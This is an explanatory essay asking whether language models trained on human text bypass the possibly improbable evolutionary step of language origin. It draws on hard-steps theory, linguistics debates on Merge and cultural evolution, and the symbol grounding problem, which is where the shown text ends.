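# Does training on human text let AI skip the hard step of evolving language?

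## What a hard step is and why language may be one

In theories of how often intelligent life arises, a hard step is a development that is necessary for intelligent observers to exist but is expected to take longer than their planet can support life. Most planets that face such a step become uninhabitable before it happens. Candidates from Earth's history include the origin of life, the first cells with a nucleus, the first animals and the emergence of humans. Some accounts of human evolution treat language as the improbable part of the emergence of humans.

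People who forecast human-level AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human performance in virtually every domain of interest, have often argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to do it before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that this argument assumes human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. If it was hard, and the hard part was the origin of language, then developers who had to solve the same problem might need much longer than the argument suggests. It is hard to tell whether forecasts should be lengthened for this reason, because we know the history of only one planet, and the fact that language arose there is weak evidence of how likely it was.

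### Carter's two timescales

The physicist Brandon Carter set out the hard-steps argument in 1983 by comparing two seemingly unrelated lengths of time. Intelligent observers took nearly 5 billion years to appear after the Earth formed, a time that depended on biology. The Sun burns hydrogen for about 10 billion years, a time that depends on nuclear physics and that Carter took as the limit on life on Earth. The two times agree to within a factor of two.

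The third quantity is the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if the planet lasted forever. Nobody can measure it. If it were far shorter than the Sun's lifetime, observers should find themselves on a young planet, and Carter thought it "hard to think of any particular reason" why humans should have arrived so late. If it roughly matched the Sun's lifetime, that would be a coincidence between unrelated processes, which Carter set aside as implausible unless the other options failed. That left an average time far longer than the Sun's lifetime. On that view, most Earth-like planets never produce observers, and the few that do must produce them before their star dies.

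Shulman and Bostrom restate this in terms of probability. Biology provides no direct estimate of the average time, so the starting guess should spread over many orders of magnitude, with only a small share of the probability between one and ten billion years. Earth's late date then rules out most of the short times. It doesn't rule out the long ones, because observers on a lucky planet would see what humans see. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends a good deal on how widely one spreads the starting guess, and new information about biology could narrow that guess.

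*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) gives the example of an ordinary die. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws, but they count as a hard step if there is time for only a dozen. The average wait for such a pair is 42 throws, and a dozen throws will produce one about a quarter of the time. So a hard step may be only moderately unlikely. It may also be so unlikely that it happens once in the observable universe.

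The mathematics is short. Suppose that a step has a small, constant chance λ of occurring in each unit of time. The chance that it has occurred by time t is then about λt. If two steps must come in order, the first has to fall somewhere before t and the second somewhere between the first and t, and adding up the possibilities gives λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps the same sum gives

P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

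so the chance of completing n hard steps by time t grows as t to the power n. A planet that stays habitable twice as long has about twice the chance of passing one hard step and 32 times the chance of passing five.

Among planets that finish all n steps before their habitable window closes at time T, the share that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The rates λ cancel out, so the finishing time is evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard they were. The steps divide the window into n+1 intervals of equal average length, so the last step falls, on average, n/(n+1) of the way through.

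In 1983 Carter estimated that humans arrived about halfway through the window, which suits one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate research shortened the window, because the aging Sun will probably make the Earth too hot in about a billion years. On that estimate, humans arrived about five-sixths of the way through, and the formula gives n = 5. Carter allowed a range of four to eight and settled on five or six after comparing the predicted spacing with the fossil record. Larger numbers fit less well. Using the same model, the economist Robin Hanson calculated in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years to spare, only 21% of planets with evolved intelligence would have reached it as early as Earth did. The power rule gives the same figure for a window of 5.5 billion years, since (4.4/5.5)⁷ is 0.21.

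### Why success hides the odds

The canceled rates are a mathematical form of the observation selection effect, in which observers always find that their own evolution succeeded, however improbable it was. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two imaginary universes. In one, most planets with life produce human-level intelligence, while in the other only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both universes, every civilization finds that each step in its own evolution succeeded, so its members cannot tell which universe they live in just from the fact that they evolved.

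Hanson uses locks to make the same point about single steps. Someone must pick five locks by trial and error, without remembering failed combinations. The locks have one to five dials of ten numbers each, and the expected times range from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours. The table gives the expected times, one set of actual times with no deadline, and one set from a run that opened all five locks within an hour. Each set of actual times is sorted from shortest to longest.

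| Dials on the lock | Expected time (hours) | Actual times, no deadline | Actual times, run finished within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00881 | 0.00491 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.0823 | 0.0865 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.096 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 10 | 15.93 | 0.281 |
| 5 | 100 | 200.4 | 0.321 |

Without a deadline, anyone could match the times to the locks. When there is a deadline and only successes are reported, the two easy locks still stand out, but the other three times are nearly alike, and the 0.321 hours need not belong to the hardest lock. This is because any run in which the hundred-hour lock took close to a hundred hours missed the deadline and went unreported. By a rough calculation, about one attempt in ten thousand succeeds. If the hundred-hour lock instead had an expected time of a million years, successes would be about ninety million times rarer, but the reported times would look the same.

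The record of human prehistory is filtered in this way. If language appeared fairly soon after apes with the right traits existed, that alone would not show that language was easy to evolve. We can still learn something from the record about the number and spacing of the hard steps, as we can from the locks.

Philosophers disagree about whether selection hides the odds this completely. The reasoning so far uses the Self-Sampling Assumption, on which observers should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. A rival approach adds the Self-Indication Assumption, on which one's own existence is a reason to favor hypotheses with many observers. If the two universes started out equally probable, this makes the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the hard one, because it has more planets with observers like us by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that someone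 who accepts the second assumption can almost ignore the extreme scenario, though evolution might still be some orders of magnitude harder than one success per solar system. They also note the awkward consequence that anyone who starts with even a tiny probability that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it. They leave the dispute open, and the worry about language matters mainly to people who reject the second assumption.

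### At most one hard step since the chimpanzees

Under the first assumption, timing limits how many hard steps could have occurred in any short period of history. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor roughly 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom are confident that at most one hard step could have occurred since then.

Suppose that there were five hard steps and that the last ended 4 billion years after the start. Given that all five were completed, each of the other four was equally likely to have happened at any time in those 4 billion years. Six million years is 0.15% of that time, so the chance that one of the four happened in the final 6 million years is about 4 × 0.15%, or 0.6%. With seven hard steps, the chance would be about 0.9%.

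This matters for language because other major changes happened in the human line during the same period. Brains grew, toolmaking became elaborate, and people began to build up knowledge across generations. If the origin of language was a hard step, those other changes were probably easy or part of the same step. If brain growth was the hard step instead, language was probably easy once brains had grown. The model does not support forecasts that assume several separate, very unlikely steps between apes and humans with advanced technology.

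The model leaves room for one recent hard step but does not require one. The last hard step could have been the origin of animals some 600 million years ago, with only ordinary evolution since then. The timing of language is even some evidence against its being a hard step, though how strong depends on when language first became possible. Suppose that it could arise only from an ape much like the common ancestor, and that a billion habitable years remained when that ancestor lived. If language was a hard step, then among planets where it arose in time, it would be about equally likely to arise at any point in the billion years, and would do so within the first 6 million years in only about 0.6% of cases. If it was an easy step, such an early arrival would be unsurprising. This evidence is weaker if language could also have arisen from other clever animals. If suitable animals have existed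 for the past 100 million years, the chance of an arrival as early as the human one is about 9%. Nobody knows which animals would have been suitable, so the timing lowers the odds that language was a hard step but does not settle the matter.

Both calculations assume that each step has a constant chance per unit of time and stays passed once it is passed. Shulman and Bostrom discuss ways these assumptions could fail. Extinctions might undo a step, in which case successful planets would tend to show shorter delays and the model would undercount the hard steps. They think the extra chances provided by a longer history greatly reduce this problem. They worry more about dead ends. If an inferior design for a nervous system usually arises first, quickly fills the available niches and blocks better designs, then few planets get past that point, but those that do show no unusual delay. Language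 could conceivably be similar, if most clever species settle into a system of calls that serves them well but never develops into language. Its improbability would then not show up in the timing.

### How language gets onto the list

Carter's two candidates for hard steps in 1983 were the origin of the genetic code and what he called "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". He did not name language. By 2007 he was describing the last hard step in one place as the large brain that intelligent observation needs, and in another as the emergence of civilization.

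Other writers have been equally imprecise. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) compiles eight published lists of candidates, from Carter's in 1983 to one from 2021. *Homo sapiens* and the origin of life are the only candidates on all eight, followed by cells with a nucleus, which are on six. *Homo sapiens* appears on every list partly because the paper merges "human intelligence", "civilization" and similar phrases into one category. The lists agree that something improbable may have happened late in the lineage leading to humans, but they differ on what it was.

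Language appears on a related list, the eight major transitions in evolution that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described in 1995. Most of these were changes in how living things store and transmit information. The eighth was the change from primate societies to human societies, with language in parentheses. Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson later drew on these transitions for their hard steps. Mills and colleagues call that a category error, because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry had not set out to list what human intelligence needed, and because the field has since narrowed the term to cases in which independent organisms merge into a new kind of individual. Language doesn't fit that narrower definition of a "major" transition, but it could still have been very unlikely to arise.

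Animal intelligence gives a stronger reason to look for a hard step close to humans. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence independently, which suggests that developing a brain like theirs from a simple nervous system did not take extreme luck. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily; it is a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus; or the distant common ancestor of these animals was lucky enough to have a brain design that was easy to extend. If the second is true, a hard step separates clever animals from people, and language is an obvious candidate. Language is therefore one possible reading of the *Homo sapiens* entry, though nobody has shown that it is the right one.

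### The case for no hard steps at all

Mills and colleagues go further and question whether any item on the lists was hard. Carter had dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Geologists can offer several reasons, of which oxygen is the clearest. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's atmospheric oxygen. The air reached that level reliably only some 400 to 420 million years ago, so humans could not have lived here for about the first 91% of the Earth's history. Open fires need even more oxygen, about 88% of the present level. On this view, humans appeared late because the environment could not support them earlier, and earlier candidates for hard steps, such as the first animals, each had to wait for their own suitable conditions.

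They also answer the observation that each candidate happened only once. A step may look unique because other lineages that achieved it died out and left no trace, or because the first to achieve it took over the niche and shut out later arrivals. Humans could be a case of either, since Neanderthals no longer exist and anthropologists still debate whether modern humans drove them out. Nearly every ability behind human technology, including communication, also has some counterpart in other animals. This last point is weaker than it looks for language, because a counterpart shows only that evolution could get started, and the dispute is about getting from animal signals to a full language.

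"We do not claim to have successfully falsified the hard-steps model", the paper says, only to have built a testable alternative to it. It acknowledges that its five leading candidates for hard steps fall at fairly regular intervals, 0.84 billion years apart on average, much as the older model predicts. It proposes using telescopes to test the alternative. If there are no hard steps, signs of technology should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

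Carter had considered the oxygen argument before Mills and colleagues made it. If breathable air arrived late and the Sun will soon make Earth uninhabitable, the window for humans to evolve is shorter than he had supposed, and he calculates that the estimate falls back to one or two hard steps. The oxygen dates that Mills and colleagues use push it lower still. On those dates, humans arrived 400 million years into a window with about a billion years left, or 29% of the way through. A single hard step would produce an arrival that early 29% of the time. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, our late arrival is much weaker evidence for a string of improbable events, though one improbable event near the origin of humans would still fit the dates. Their alternative explains why language did not evolve a billion years ago, but it leaves open how likely language was to evolve once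 the air was breathable.

### How a language model learns

The other half of the problem concerns machines that acquire language differently. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text. The network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. These start at random values, so the model's output is gibberish at first.

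Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the penalty, makes the adjustments, and repeats the process on more text. The books, web pages, computer code and transcripts it uses can total trillions of tokens, most of them traditionally produced by people.

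The developers choose the network's overall design and the procedure for adjusting its weights, and they supply the text, but they don't give it rules of grammar or a dictionary. Grammar helps with prediction, since a plural subject makes a plural verb more likely. Information about a passage's topic also helps, since the word after "the capital of France is" depends on geography as much as on syntax.

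After pretraining, developers usually train the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the kinds of attempt that score well become more likely. Pretraining comes first because a network with random weights would almost never produce an attempt that earned a useful score, so there would be almost nothing to reinforce.

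## Setting out the argument and finding what it depends on

The first people to use language had no examples to learn from, but a language model has trillions of tokens, most of them written by people who had learned language from someone else. According to the inherited-text argument, a model trained on human text receives language and the culture recorded in it. The improbability of inventing language therefore need not bind AI, meaning that AI developers need not solve the same improbable problem that evolution solved.

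### The premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The origin of language may have been very improbable.
2. If it was, the improbable part was creating a language where none existed, and not passing on a language that people already had.
3. Human text contains the finished product: working languages, and much of the knowledge that people have recorded in them.
4. A learning system that developers can afford to build and train can extract this product from text.
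5. Therefore the improbability of the origin of language need not bind AI.

Premise 1 is a concession, made for the sake of argument, that language was hard to evolve. Someone who rejects it because they think language evolved easily has no reason to forecast later AI because of language. So attacking this premise doesn't help the case for later AI.

Premise 2 is much more important. Children everywhere learn the language around them within a few years, which shows that passing on a language is easy for learners with human brains, but it may not be easy for other learners. If our ancestors needed an improbable change in the brain before they could learn any language, then creating the first language was not the only improbable step, and a machine might need some counterpart to that change.

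Premise 3 is hard to deny, though text leaves out the speakers' tone of voice, their gestures and the things they were looking at. Whether these omissions matter is a question about grounding, the connection between words and what they refer to, whether through perception, action or some other means.

Premise 4 includes the word "afford" because an unlimited search could find a program to fit any body of text, but that would not help developers if the search needed more computing power than the world has. Language models that write fluent prose are direct evidence for the premise, but their fluency doesn't prove that they have extracted everything that made language useful to people.

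The argument requires no luck beyond the evolution of language. Any civilization that can build computers already has language, so its AI developers will always have something to train on. The same selection effect hides how improbable the evolution of language was.

### Two conclusions that do not follow

Training on text helps AI with language at most, so other hard steps may still stand in the way. Developers can avoid some of them by other means, since nobody needs to recreate the first cell to build a computer. Others may remain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that nervous systems evolved only once, so there could be "extraordinary design difficulty" in early neurons that today's computer models of neurons miss. Another candidate is the brain design of the common ancestor of humans and octopuses. If either was a hard step, developers have to find an equivalent themselves, because books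 written by people with such brains would not contain the design.

The argument also doesn't show that human-level AI is near. Removing one obstacle doesn't show how many others remain or how long they will take to overcome. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about evolutionary arguments in general. Even if human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, concluding that it won't be extremely hard for engineers requires a separate premise, which needs support from other evidence, such as the record of AI research. A step that was ordinary for evolution may still have taken millions of years of selection.

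The argument removes only one reason for expecting human-level AI later. The forecast still depends on all the other considerations.

### Where the argument comes from

Shulman and Bostrom reasoned the same way about a different step. They asked how much of evolution's work engineers would have to repeat if they bred AI with evolutionary algorithms, which copy, vary and select programs. Molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all the selection in Earth's history, but engineers would not have to reinvent the molecules that cells use to handle energy, because computers run on electricity.

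Electricity can completely replace cellular energy because a processor needs only current, whereas text is a product of the hard step, the evolution of language. If the improbable part of language is in its writers' brains and not in the text, developers have gained less from the text than they seem to have.

The argument about language appeared in 2020, in an exchange between two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and Steven Byrnes. Ngo had written a post on how much the training environment matters for building general intelligence. He took seriously the idea that few environments straightforwardly reward general intelligence and most leave a system stuck with narrow skills, which he called the hard paths hypothesis. Programs that mastered chess and Go, for example, were good only at those games. He thought the fact that humans evolved general intelligence could not refute the hypothesis, because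 of the observation selection effect.

Byrnes replied that language posed a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution. Speakers have to put rich ideas into sounds, and listeners have to try to match those sounds to rich ideas, but neither habit is much use without the other. He suspected that problems like this were why human-like intelligence took so long to evolve, though he admitted he had not thought about it much. He said AI would not face them, and cited as evidence GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released that year, which had picked up a wide range of human-like concepts just from predicting text.

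Ngo agreed and edited his post, which now grants that AI systems trained on gigabytes of language "won't need to derive language from scratch like humans did". But he doubted that text alone would be enough for reasoning. He thought it plausible that training on text would level off before it produced a model that could reason well, and he compared GPT-3's success with language, as a weaker case of the same thing, to the success of chess programs. Byrnes also thought that models like GPT-3 would fall short, but he blamed the design of the network and expected a better design to get much further on the same text. So the two disagreed about what AI was missing, and neither thought it was the origin of language. (Byrnes returned to the subject in 2025 with an objection based on the human ability to invent languages.)

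Their disagreement never got a clean test, because developers now add reinforcement learning after pretraining on text. The reasoning of current models is therefore not evidence about what text alone can do. It is still relevant to forecasts, which depend on whether pretraining gives developers a good enough starting point.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, makes that case with an often-repeated comparison: "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." He made the same comparison that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Both times he was talking about how a learner gets started. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes because evolution has already set up its brain. It could not do this if it had to discover running by twitching its muscles at random. Developers can't rerun evolution,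 but they can train a network to imitate a great many internet documents, which gets it to the point where reinforcement learning can work.

The comparison is therefore about inborn abilities in general. Karpathy did not claim that text lets AI skip a hard step in the origin of language, though his view fits well with premise 4. He was answering Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who would prefer AI to learn from its own experience, as a squirrel does. The inherited-text argument would not cover a system like that, because the system would not start with human language.

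### What may have been improbable

The phrase "the origin of language" covers at least four different things, and text does not help equally with all of them.

One is the set of shared conventions that any language needs. A word works only if other people use it the same way, so the first speaker of a new word gains nothing from it. This is Byrnes's chicken-and-egg problem. The problem doesn't arise for a language model, because millions of people already use the words in its training text in much the same way.

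Brain changes for learning language are another candidate. An acquisition ability is whatever lets a learner pick up an existing language from examples of its use. Learners differ a good deal in what they find easy. Rats can learn to associate sounds with shocks and tastes with nausea, but not sounds with nausea or tastes with shocks, as *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* reports. The paper discusses whether the human instinct to learn language is an adaptation for language or for something broader, such as motor skills, picking up culture or general cognition. This is hard to tell from brain activity. A chess player's brain is active during a game although no part of it evolved for chess, as *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* points out. By that paper's test, an ability is specific to language only if it evolved in response to the problem of learning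 or using language. Text contains examples to learn from, but the ability to learn from them has to come from the network and the way developers train it.

Learning a language may also take less ability than inventing one. Invention capacity is whatever let humans create language, and later science and technology, without examples to copy. It could depend on the same brain changes as acquisition ability or on different ones. Text records what people invented, and often the reasoning that led them to it, but it's not clear that a learner can gain invention capacity from that record.

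The last candidate is the social and ecological conditions that made language useful. Ngo listed features of human life that may have pushed our ancestors toward general intelligence, including large groups, cooked food, cooperative hunting, long childhoods, teaching and nimble fingers. He also imagined giving another species as many neurons as humans have, without added weight or energy use, and letting its brain evolve for a hundred million years while its body stayed the same. He expected that most species would still be unable to do advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws. Many are too solitary for communication to matter much, and others could not use complex tools.

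Patel relays a similar idea from Carl Shulman and the writer Gwern. Some birds are very clever for the size of their brains, but a bird with a much bigger brain could not fly. Human ancestors had hands that could use tools, so they benefited from each small increase in intelligence.

Text does not recreate these conditions, but developers mostly don't need it to. The conditions mattered because natural selection favors whatever helps an animal leave descendants, and intelligence often doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence uses energy, slows growth, and brings little benefit when animals die young. Developers can reward good performance directly, whether or not it would have helped an animal reproduce.

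| What may have been improbable | Does text supply it? | What developers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Getting shared conventions started with no one to talk to | Yes | A learner that can pick the conventions up |
| Brain changes for learning language | No, only examples to learn from | A network and a training method that can do the same job |
| Brain changes for inventing language | Not directly, only a record of what people invented | An equivalent capacity, if AI has to invent things on that scale |
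| Social and ecological conditions | No | A training goal that rewards useful abilities |

Since the timing argument allows at most one hard step after the split from chimpanzees, it's unlikely that two of the four were separate hard steps. They could still have made up a single hard step together, perhaps because each was fairly common but they had to be present in the same animal at the same time. In that case text would supply one part of a lucky combination, and the question would be whether developers can supply the rest by ordinary engineering.

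### Was it a change in the brain?

How much text helps depends on which of the four was improbable, and linguists disagree about that. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick emphasize a genetic change in the brain. *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, a 2014 paper they wrote with Bolhuis and Tattersall, describes the change as the arrival of a single mental operation called Merge.

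Merge combines two items into a set. It can combine "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then combine that set with "ate" to make {ate, {the, apples}}. Because each result can go into the next combination, a speaker with Merge can build phrases inside phrases without limit. One of the two items may also come from inside the other. For example, Merge can combine {boys, {eat, what}} with the "what" it contains to make {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. Speakers pronounce only the first "what", as in "guess what boys eat", but listeners still understand it as the thing eaten.

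Bolhuis and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that Merge arrived recently and quickly. They know of no other species whose signals have this nested structure. Anatomically modern humans appeared about 200,000 years ago, but the oldest undisputed symbolic objects are shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved plaques about 80,000 years old. Children of any ancestry can learn any language, which suggests that the ability has not changed much since it appeared. Bolhuis and colleagues conclude that language came from "a single, rapid, emergent event", though they acknowledge that the archaeological evidence is indirect.

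Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, argue that Merge's simplicity doesn't show that it arose from a single mutation, because an operation that is simple to describe may have taken many steps to evolve. They suggest that the ability to combine two separate items came before the ability to reuse an item from inside a phrase. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, accept the general point about simplicity and agree that many steps must have come before Merge. But they argue that Merge itself can't be split, because each proposed step is Merge with an extra restriction and is therefore more complicated than Merge itself.

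*Minimalism in the Light of Biology* argues that Merge looks indivisible only because linguists use the word to cover so much. Combining items, doing so in pairs, doing so without limit and moving words around are separate properties, which could have different histories. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* addresses the claim about mutation and finds no support for it in how mutations spread.

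A forecaster can stay neutral on much of this, because the number of mutations is a poor guide to how improbable they were. Bolhuis and colleagues give adult milk digestion in dairying societies as an example of fast genetic change, and it would not count as a hard step. A single mutation might be likely in any large population of clever apes, or it might be so rare that it almost never happens. Even if the change was sudden, as Berwick and Chomsky argue, it need not have been improbable.

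If they are right, though, the chicken-and-egg problem matters less than Byrnes thought. In their account, Merge is primarily part of a system for thought, and speech is one way of expressing its results, so the first person to have it would not have needed a listener. The main obstacle would then have been the change in the brain, which text does not contain. Text also does not show the results of Merge directly. The sets that Merge forms have no order, while words on a page come one after another, so a learner has to work out the nesting from the sequence.

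The inherited-text argument could still hold, but only if training can give a network some equivalent of Merge without the mutation. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4, and the best evidence on that premise comes from experiments on what networks learn.

### Or did language adapt to the brain?

The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argue instead that languages adapted to brains that had mostly evolved for other purposes. Each generation has to learn its language from the one before, and forms that people find hard to remember, pronounce or understand are less likely to be passed on. Over many generations, a language comes to fit the people who use it. On this view, that is largely why children learn language easily.

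*Constructing a Consensus on Language Evolution?* lists the four kinds of constraint that Christiansen and Chater think shaped languages. They come from the thoughts people want to express, the machinery of hearing and speaking, the limits of memory and of processing sequences, and the demands of conversation. None of these needs to have evolved for language.

The variety of the world's languages gives this view some support. Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues note in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (2012) that some languages use tones or clicks, some don't distinguish nouns from verbs, and some pack a whole sentence into one word, yet their speakers are biologically very similar. This counts against the idea that genes specify the details of grammar. It counts less strongly against Berwick and Chomsky's view, because Merge is general enough to operate in all of these languages.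 The similarity of speakers doesn't decide between the two views either, because it could come from a recent change that everyone inherited, as Berwick and Chomsky argue, or from old, general learning abilities that everyone shares.

One of Christiansen's critics, Trettenbrein (2015), says in *Cultural recycling of neural substrates during language evolution and development* that his rejection of an inborn grammar is "premature and ill-founded" and repeats common misunderstandings of evolutionary biology.

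A middle position is also possible, in which genes and culture shaped each other. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes a model in which learners differ in how many possible languages they can learn. Learners who consider fewer possibilities settle more easily on the same language as their neighbors, so natural selection favors brains that narrow the options enough for a whole population to agree. Such a change in the brain need not have been lucky, because once people were talking, anyone who learned a little faster had an advantage, and selection could improve the ability bit by bit. If any step was improbable, it would have been getting people to start talking.

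The inherited-text argument is strongest if Christiansen and Chater are right. If human brains needed no special change for language, then much of what made language possible was the slow adaptation of conventions to learners, and text contains the result. But languages adapted to human memory and conversation, and a neural network is a different kind of learner. Something that is easy for a child because generations of children shaped it might be hard for a network. The theory also doesn't imply that the older abilities were easy to evolve. Languages adapted to the brains of unusually clever and sociable apes, and if evolving those apes required a hard step, text would not contain it.

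### Pope's case for cultural transmission

In his 2023 essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope looks at what happened after culture began. He argues against people who expect AI to improve very suddenly in many areas at once and who cite the rise of humans as a precedent. Pope thinks humans advanced so quickly because they began to pass on what they learned, and that AI will not go through a similar change.

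In most animals, nearly everything that an individual learns disappears when it dies. The next generation receives its parents' genes, which change very slowly, and starts learning again from almost nothing. Humans pass on part of what they learn through culture. Pope estimates how much difference this makes:

- A brain makes two learning updates per second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to about 1.2 billion updates.
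- Evolution makes one update per generation, when some genes become more common than others.
- One ten-thousandth of what each generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture.
- One update in a brain is worth at least as much as one update by evolution.

Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives about 120,000, and Pope concludes that culture accumulates information roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

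The calculation is rough, and Pope does not claim to have measured any of its inputs. The last assumption is the hardest to defend. Two updates in a brain may record only a second of walking down a path, while a generation of selection tests thousands of animals against everything that might kill them. If one generation of selection is worth a thousand brain updates, culture is only about 120 times faster. If, in addition, only a millionth of what people learn survives in culture, the advantage disappears. It is hard to believe the advantage is that small, since people have gone from stone tools to computers with little change in their brains. But that history is the evidence for fast cultural change, and the calculation mainly offers an explanation for it.

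The ratio explains why a species would change quickly once it could pass on what it learned, but even a very large ratio wouldn't show how likely culture was to begin. Pope describes the start of cultural accumulation as the removal of a bottleneck, but he doesn't estimate how many species ever get past it. His argument is therefore compatible with language being either a hard step or an easy one.

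He adds to the inherited-text argument a reason to think that the product matters a great deal. If humans became powerful mainly because of what they accumulated, and not because their brains were so much better than their ancestors' brains, then a machine that receives the accumulated record gets much of what made humans powerful. Patel makes this link explicit. He notes that people seem to have had modern minds 60,000 years ago but took up farming only about 10,000 years ago, and he explains the gap as the time it took to build up a culture. He suggests that language models skip that wait because they can all learn from the same body of text. Karpathy replied "Yes and no". He said that models receive human culture but do not yet have one of their own.

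The archaeological gap is weak support for Pope, because Bolhuis and colleagues point to a similar delay and explain it differently. They argue that language had not yet appeared during the long interval between modern anatomy and the first symbolic objects. Patel attributes the long interval between modern minds and farming to the time it took to use what language had made possible. Both explanations could be true because they concern different intervals, but neither interval shows whether the original change was improbable.

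### Two meanings of "language"

The inherited-text argument most often goes wrong by changing the meaning of "language" partway through. A careless version is that language was extremely improbable and text contains language, so a model trained on text has received the improbable thing.

In the first sentence, "language" may mean a capacity of the human brain. In the second, it means the words and sentences that people with that capacity have written down. The conclusion follows only if the capacity and the writing are the same thing, but a product need not contain the ability that made it, just as a recording of a piano sonata doesn't contain the ability to play the piano.

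Bolhuis and colleagues warn that researchers often leave "language" undefined, which confuses the study of its origins. They define it strictly, as a computational system in the brain, and treat speech, signing and writing as ways of expressing what that system produces. On that definition, text contains no language, so the careless argument fails at its second sentence.

Patel found the same gap in Karpathy's comparison of pretraining to evolution. He objected that evolution gave people a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it must pass on something closer to a method of learning. Pretraining, by contrast, seems to fill a network with facts.

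Karpathy agreed that the point was fair, but answered that pretraining both stores knowledge and builds working procedures inside the network. It builds procedures because a network that has found the pattern behind a text can predict it better than one that has only memorized similar texts. His example was in-context learning, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This ability develops during pretraining; developers do not program it directly. Karpathy even thinks models might be better off with less of the knowledge, if developers could remove it and keep the procedures.

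If he is right, critics can make the same mistake in reverse by concluding that a model trained on text must lack the capacity for language because text lacks it. Training can produce an ability that the data does not contain. For example, a student who hears enough sonatas and practices copying them may learn to play, even though the recordings contain no piano technique.

To avoid this confusion, the argument has to use "language" in one sense throughout. If "language" means the product, then text contains it, and the doubtful premise is the second one, that creating the product was the improbable part. Berwick and Chomsky's account gives us reason to doubt that premise, since it places the crucial change inside the brain. If "language" means the capacity, then premise 3 is false as stated, and would have to be replaced with the claim that training on text can produce an equivalent capacity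 at a cost developers can afford. That claim is about neural networks, and we can test it without settling how language began. But the test has to match the capacity in question. If a model learns English from a trillion words, that shows it has some ability to acquire a language, but not that it could have invented one.

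## Checking whether text carries enough about the world

Writers can leave a lot out when they describe rain, because they and their readers have usually stood in it. Recipe writers can say to knead dough until it is elastic without explaining what elastic dough feels like, because anyone who has stretched a rubber band can guess. A language model trained only on text has to learn from the recipe without ever having touched anything.

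The grounding objection is an objection to premise 3 of the inherited-text argument, that text contains the finished product. If words get their meaning from contact with the things they refer to, text contains only part of the product, and the rest is in the experience of the people who wrote it. To judge the objection, a forecaster needs to know whether the missing part would stop AI from doing things people can do and, if so, how hard it would be to supply.

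### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when writing about programs that handled symbols by explicit rules. Such a program might have a symbol for "chair" and rules connecting it to "furniture" and "sit", but the symbol is connected to chairs only when a person reads it. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) compares this to a book, whose words have meaning only to its readers.

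Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every character she looks up is defined by more characters, so she never gets from a character to the thing it stands for. He thought someone might be able to learn Chinese this way as a second language, since scholars have deciphered dead languages using a language they already knew and a general idea of what people write about. But someone learning it this way as a first language would have nothing to start from, and he thought rule-based programs were in that position.

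The example builds on the Chinese Room, in which the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for characters he can't read. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, points out that Searle meant his argument to cover neural networks as well as symbolic programs, while Harnad's covered only symbolic programs. Harnad also thought the problem could be solved.

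*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) sets out Harnad's solution. The senses first produce copies of what reaches them, which let a perceiver tell whether two things differ and by how much. The perceiver then reduces these copies to the features that pick out a category, such as horses, and names the category. Once it has a basic stock of names, it can build the rest of the vocabulary by combining them. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, can recognize the first zebra she sees.

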